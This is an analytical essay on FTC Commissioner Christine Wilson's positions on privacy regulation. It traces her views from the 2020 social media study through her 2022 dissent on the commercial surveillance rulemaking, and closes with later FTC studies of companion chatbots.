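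The staff had said they did not endorse moderation based on political views. According to Holyoak, who thought this disclaimer inadequate, Khan relied on it in her own statement. Khan also argued that concentrated markets let a few executives decide whose views people hear. Ferguson agreed, but doubted that more competition would be enough to prevent censorship. The fear that the report would affect speech is plausible but speculative, since neither Republican could yet point to a company that had changed its moderation because of it.

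Holyoak's criticism of the economics is harder to dismiss. She asked what would happen to free services, small advertisers and people who earn money from their videos if companies collected less data and sold fewer targeted ads. She complained that the staff had recommended large changes without working through these effects. Yet the FTC had used Specification 12 to demand the companies' business plans, budgets and financial projections, which might have helped it estimate them.

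## How the statement fits Wilson's record on technology regulation

Like Holyoak, Wilson worried about what privacy rules might cost. But by 2019 she had decided that the market for personal data did not work properly and that Congress should pass a national privacy law. She came to this view despite openly opposing most regulation. In *Free Markets, Regulation, and Legislation* (2020), a speech to the Free State Foundation, she praised President Trump's order that agencies repeal two regulations for every new one. She also described how the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to protect shippers, later protected barges by stopping railroads from cutting their prices.

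### The economic case for a privacy law

Wilson argued that competition usually protects consumers, because sellers have reason to describe their products truthfully and unhappy customers can go elsewhere. She saw two lasting market defects in privacy. The first was information asymmetry, where one side of a bargain knows something important that the other doesn't. If two free weather apps look alike but only one sells its users' locations, the other wins no customers by not selling them, because users can't see the difference.

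The second defect was the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the bargain. In its case against Facebook, for example, the FTC said the company let outside developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps. Those friends lost some privacy because of someone else's choice.

Wilson also disagreed with commentators who conclude that people don't really care about privacy because they say they value it and then give it away, a pattern known as the "privacy paradox". She replied that many people misunderstand the bargain, citing a 2015 survey in which 58% of respondents wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information without permission. Others, she said, have given up because managing their data takes too much effort, with some mobile apps asking for more than 200 permissions.

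Her main remedy was transparency, which addresses the first defect much better than the second. A clearer notice doesn't help the friend who never saw the app, and somebody who has given up on 200 permissions may not read it. Wilson also wanted companies to assess and document privacy risks, and she wanted Congress to let the FTC fine violators, oversee non-profits and telephone companies, and update the law through narrow rules. She warned against copying Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, citing research that it may have reduced venture capital investment and entrenched the dominant firms in digital advertising.

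Wilson thought Congress should write privacy law because privacy involves value judgments that elected officials should make. In *Exploring Options* (2021), a lecture at Duke University, she discussed the two disputes that were holding up a federal law: whether it should override state privacy laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue under it. She wanted a single national standard and distrusted class actions. Yet the Duke students who worked with her found that federal laws rarely override a whole field of state law and more often set a minimum that states may exceed.

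### Children and civil liberties

On children, Wilson was more cautious than many of the advocates who welcomed the 2020 study. In *The FTC's Role in Supporting Online Safety* (2019), she defended the agency's cases against YouTube and Musical.ly, now TikTok, for collecting children's data without parental consent. She also described three dating apps where FTC staff could find users as young as 12. Google and Apple removed the apps from their stores after the FTC complained. But she said that most online dangers to children, such as bullying and grooming, were outside the agency's powers, and that keeping children safe "begins at home". The joint statement's question about children fits this record, since parents cannot supervise what companies conceal from them.

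During the pandemic, Wilson raised privacy concerns about government as well as business. In *Privacy in the Time of COVID-19* (2020), an article for the blog Truth on the Market, she described how Taiwan used phone signals to detect people leaving quarantine and how Poland made people prove with selfies that they were at home. She objected to Professor Jane Bambauer's proposal that phone companies share location data for contact tracing even when customers had refused. Wilson wrote that companies had been "hoovering up personal data for years" in the name of advertising, and that the same data could be used to restrict movement, association and speech.

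Wilson made a legal argument about privacy to senators in her *Oral Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson, FTC* (2020). The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and courts ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Wilson argued that if people come to accept that nothing is private, they lose that expectation and the protection that depends on it.

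Wilson did not need to borrow the joint statement's language of surveillance from Chopra, because she had already used it in her April article. There she quoted Paul Ohm, a law professor, on how "corporate surveillance of our private lives" expands police surveillance. Chopra objected to surveillance mainly because it gave companies power over their users. Wilson shared some of that concern, but she was also thinking about what the state might do with the companies' data.

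### Where the allies disagreed

At an October 2019 event (Brookings, 2019), Wilson said that she and Slaughter agreed on almost everything in privacy. Slaughter replied, "Not true on every issue." Three months earlier, they had voted on opposite sides of the FTC's largest privacy case.

The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. In July 2019 Wilson, Simons and Phillips voted to settle for $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty ever imposed. Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of each new product. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complied with the order. Chopra and Slaughter dissented. They thought the fine was too low and objected that the settlement let top executives off, according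 to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses*.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra argued that Facebook's violations came from its business model of "mass surveillance" for behavioural advertising, which the settlement did not change. He also wrote that targeted advertising influenced the secret algorithms that rank each user's feed. In February 2020, he and Wilson asked the FTC to study something close to what he had already stated as fact.

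Wilson defended the settlement in her *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019), calling its requirements "speed bumps" for Zuckerberg. She said she shared concerns about how companies collect data and make money from it. But the FTC was enforcing an order against one company, and she thought it should not use the case to set standards for others. In her view, Congress should decide what data companies may collect and how they may use it.

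She was less strict about this in February 2021, two months after the joint statement. Slaughter was acting chair by then. *FTC Commissioner Wilson Signals Openness to Data Privacy Rulemaking*, an item reposted by the privacy blogger known as Dissent (2021), covers her remarks at a conference. She said she hoped Congress would pass a law, but if it didn't, "maybe we do spend that time" on an FTC privacy rule.

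That July the FTC, then chaired by Khan, changed how it makes rules. Section 18 of the FTC Act allows the agency to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, after a process that can include hearings and the cross-examination of witnesses. Under the new procedures the chair, rather than the agency's chief administrative law judge, would choose the official who ran those hearings, and the commissioners would decide which facts were in dispute. The majority also dropped the requirement for a staff report on the evidence. Wilson's allies from December 2020, Slaughter and Chopra, were both in that majority, and Slaughter defended the changes in a statement that Chopra joined.

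In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2021), the majority commissioners cited their duty to avoid "unnecessary costs or delay". Wilson conceded in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2021) that the new procedures might satisfy the statute, but she objected to them on historical grounds. In the 1970s the FTC had tried to regulate much of the economy at once, and had proposed banning all advertising on television programmes for young children. Congress responded by cutting the FTC's funding and powers and adding steps to the rulemaking process. The FTC later supplemented some of those steps with its own safeguards.

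She and Phillips argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips* (2021) that the majority could now keep inconvenient facts off the record. This was a fair worry about the chair's new power, though they also pointed out that a court could set aside a rule if the FTC had wrongly prevented the disclosure of important facts. Their argument for the staff report was stronger, because the report would have taken little extra time and let the public check the agency's reasoning.

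### The 2022 dissent

In February 2022, Wilson told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that she opposed more regulation both personally and professionally, according to the National Law Review (2022). She still supported gathering and publishing information. In June, the FTC voted 4–1 to send Congress a report on using AI to combat online harms. Wilson voted for it and issued a concurring statement, while Phillips dissented. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Report to Congress on Using AI to Combat Online Harms*, the report included a warning that AI tools can be inaccurate or biased and can encourage "invasive forms of commercial surveillance".

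Two months later, Wilson opposed a proposal with that phrase in its title. On 11 August 2022 the FTC issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the first formal step towards a rule, in which the agency asks the public whether and how to regulate. The FTC's *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR* (2022) covered nearly everything companies do with consumer data, from collecting and analysing to selling it. Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had taken Chopra's seat, voted for the notice. Wilson and Phillips voted against it and wrote separate dissents, according to Sidley's *FTC ANPR Notice Explores Wide Ranging Topics for Privacy and Cybersecurity Rulemaking* (2022).

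In her dissent, Wilson gave most weight to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved in July. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect, overridden most state privacy laws and allowed some private lawsuits. It was close to the national law she had wanted for years. She feared that its opponents would use the FTC's notice as an excuse to derail it by arguing that the agency was already dealing with the problem.

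The fear was reasonable, but the bill ran into the obstacles Wilson had described at Duke. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken Californians' existing protections, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The House never voted on the bill, and it expired in January 2023. The FTC's notice seems to have made little difference.

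Wilson's next objection was that the 2021 changes had reduced the public's opportunities to comment and given the chair too much control over the process. This objection was weak against the notice, which invited public comment, but it would have mattered more at the later hearings.

She also complained that the notice went "far afield" of practices the FTC knew to be unlawful and widespread. By law, the agency must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule, but the FTC was not yet proposing one and was still asking about prevalence. The better criticism was that the FTC issued the notice before publishing the results of its social media study, which might have supplied some of the missing evidence. The commissioners had said 20 months earlier, in 2020, that research would inform policy.

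Wilson then warned that the courts were losing patience with agencies that exceeded their powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court had unanimously held that the FTC had been obtaining money from wrongdoers under a provision that did not allow it. In June 2022 the Court limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over emissions from power plants, reasoning that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide very important questions. A sweeping privacy rule based on a general ban on unfair practices would clearly have been open to legal challenge.

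Wilson's last reason was that, as she wrote, Khan's public statements gave her no basis to believe the chair would keep a rule within the agency's legal limits. Readers who trusted Khan had no reason to share this judgment, but it helps explain why Wilson could consider a rulemaking in February 2021 and oppose one 18 months later. In between, the FTC had gained a new chair with more control over the process, and Congress had a serious bill before it.

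The FTC had not proposed a rule by the time Khan left in January 2025. A second bipartisan bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. That same year, FTC staff again asked Congress for privacy legislation in their report on the study. The United States still appears to have no comprehensive national privacy law in late 2026.

### Consistency and its limits

A defender of Wilson can explain these votes by a division of labour in which the FTC finds facts and Congress writes the rules. Her remarks on Facebook, her speeches of 2020 and 2021 and her vote on the AI report all fit this explanation. So does the joint statement, in which the three commissioners asked for information and proposed no remedy. Her openness to a privacy rulemaking in early 2021 fits less well. She was open to it only as a fallback if Congress failed to act, but this shows that she did not think an FTC privacy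 rule wrong in principle.

A critic would say that Wilson helped make the case for regulation and then resisted it. In 2020 she signed a statement that treated surveillance as the industry's main fault. In 2022 her colleagues put the word "surveillance" in the title of their notice, and she objected to the notice's breadth much as Phillips had objected to the breadth of the 2020 orders. Her positions are in tension, because she had been willing to compel nine companies to answer more than 50 demands, some of them about matters far from privacy, yet she thought asking the public voluntary questions about data practices went too far.

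Wilson could reply that breadth is more dangerous in a rulemaking, because an overbroad rule binds companies across the economy and exposes them to fines, while a study that is too broad wastes time and produces muddled findings. That answer is good but incomplete. It does not show that the 2020 orders were well drafted, and the rulemaking notice alone did not bind anyone.

The charge about language is weaker than it looks. Chopra had been attacking "mass surveillance" since at least July 2019, so the 2022 majority hardly needed Wilson's signature to adopt the theme. Wilson did think companies watch people too closely, but that belief did not commit her to a particular regulator, and she wanted Congress to deal with the problem. The critic is right that the joint statement contained no hint of this preference. A reader who knew only that text could easily have expected her to support what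 the FTC did in 2022.

### Resignation and later studies

Wilson announced her resignation in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2023, accusing Khan of disregarding the rule of law and due process. In March, her last month in office, the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to eight social media and video streaming companies, asking how they screen out deceptive advertising. Wilson still supported the study in her oral remarks, but worried about the resources it would take. Phillips, who had left the agency by then, had raised the same concern about the 2020 study that Wilson backed.

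In January 2025, Wilson co-moderated a panel on AI at which Holyoak, one of the panellists, suggested that the FTC use Section 6(b) to study children's use of chatbots. Wilson's role as a moderator doesn't show that she agreed with the proposal.

That September, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on chatbots that act as companions. The agency wanted to know how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they do with the personal information people disclose in conversation. The study had seven recipients, again below the threshold of ten.
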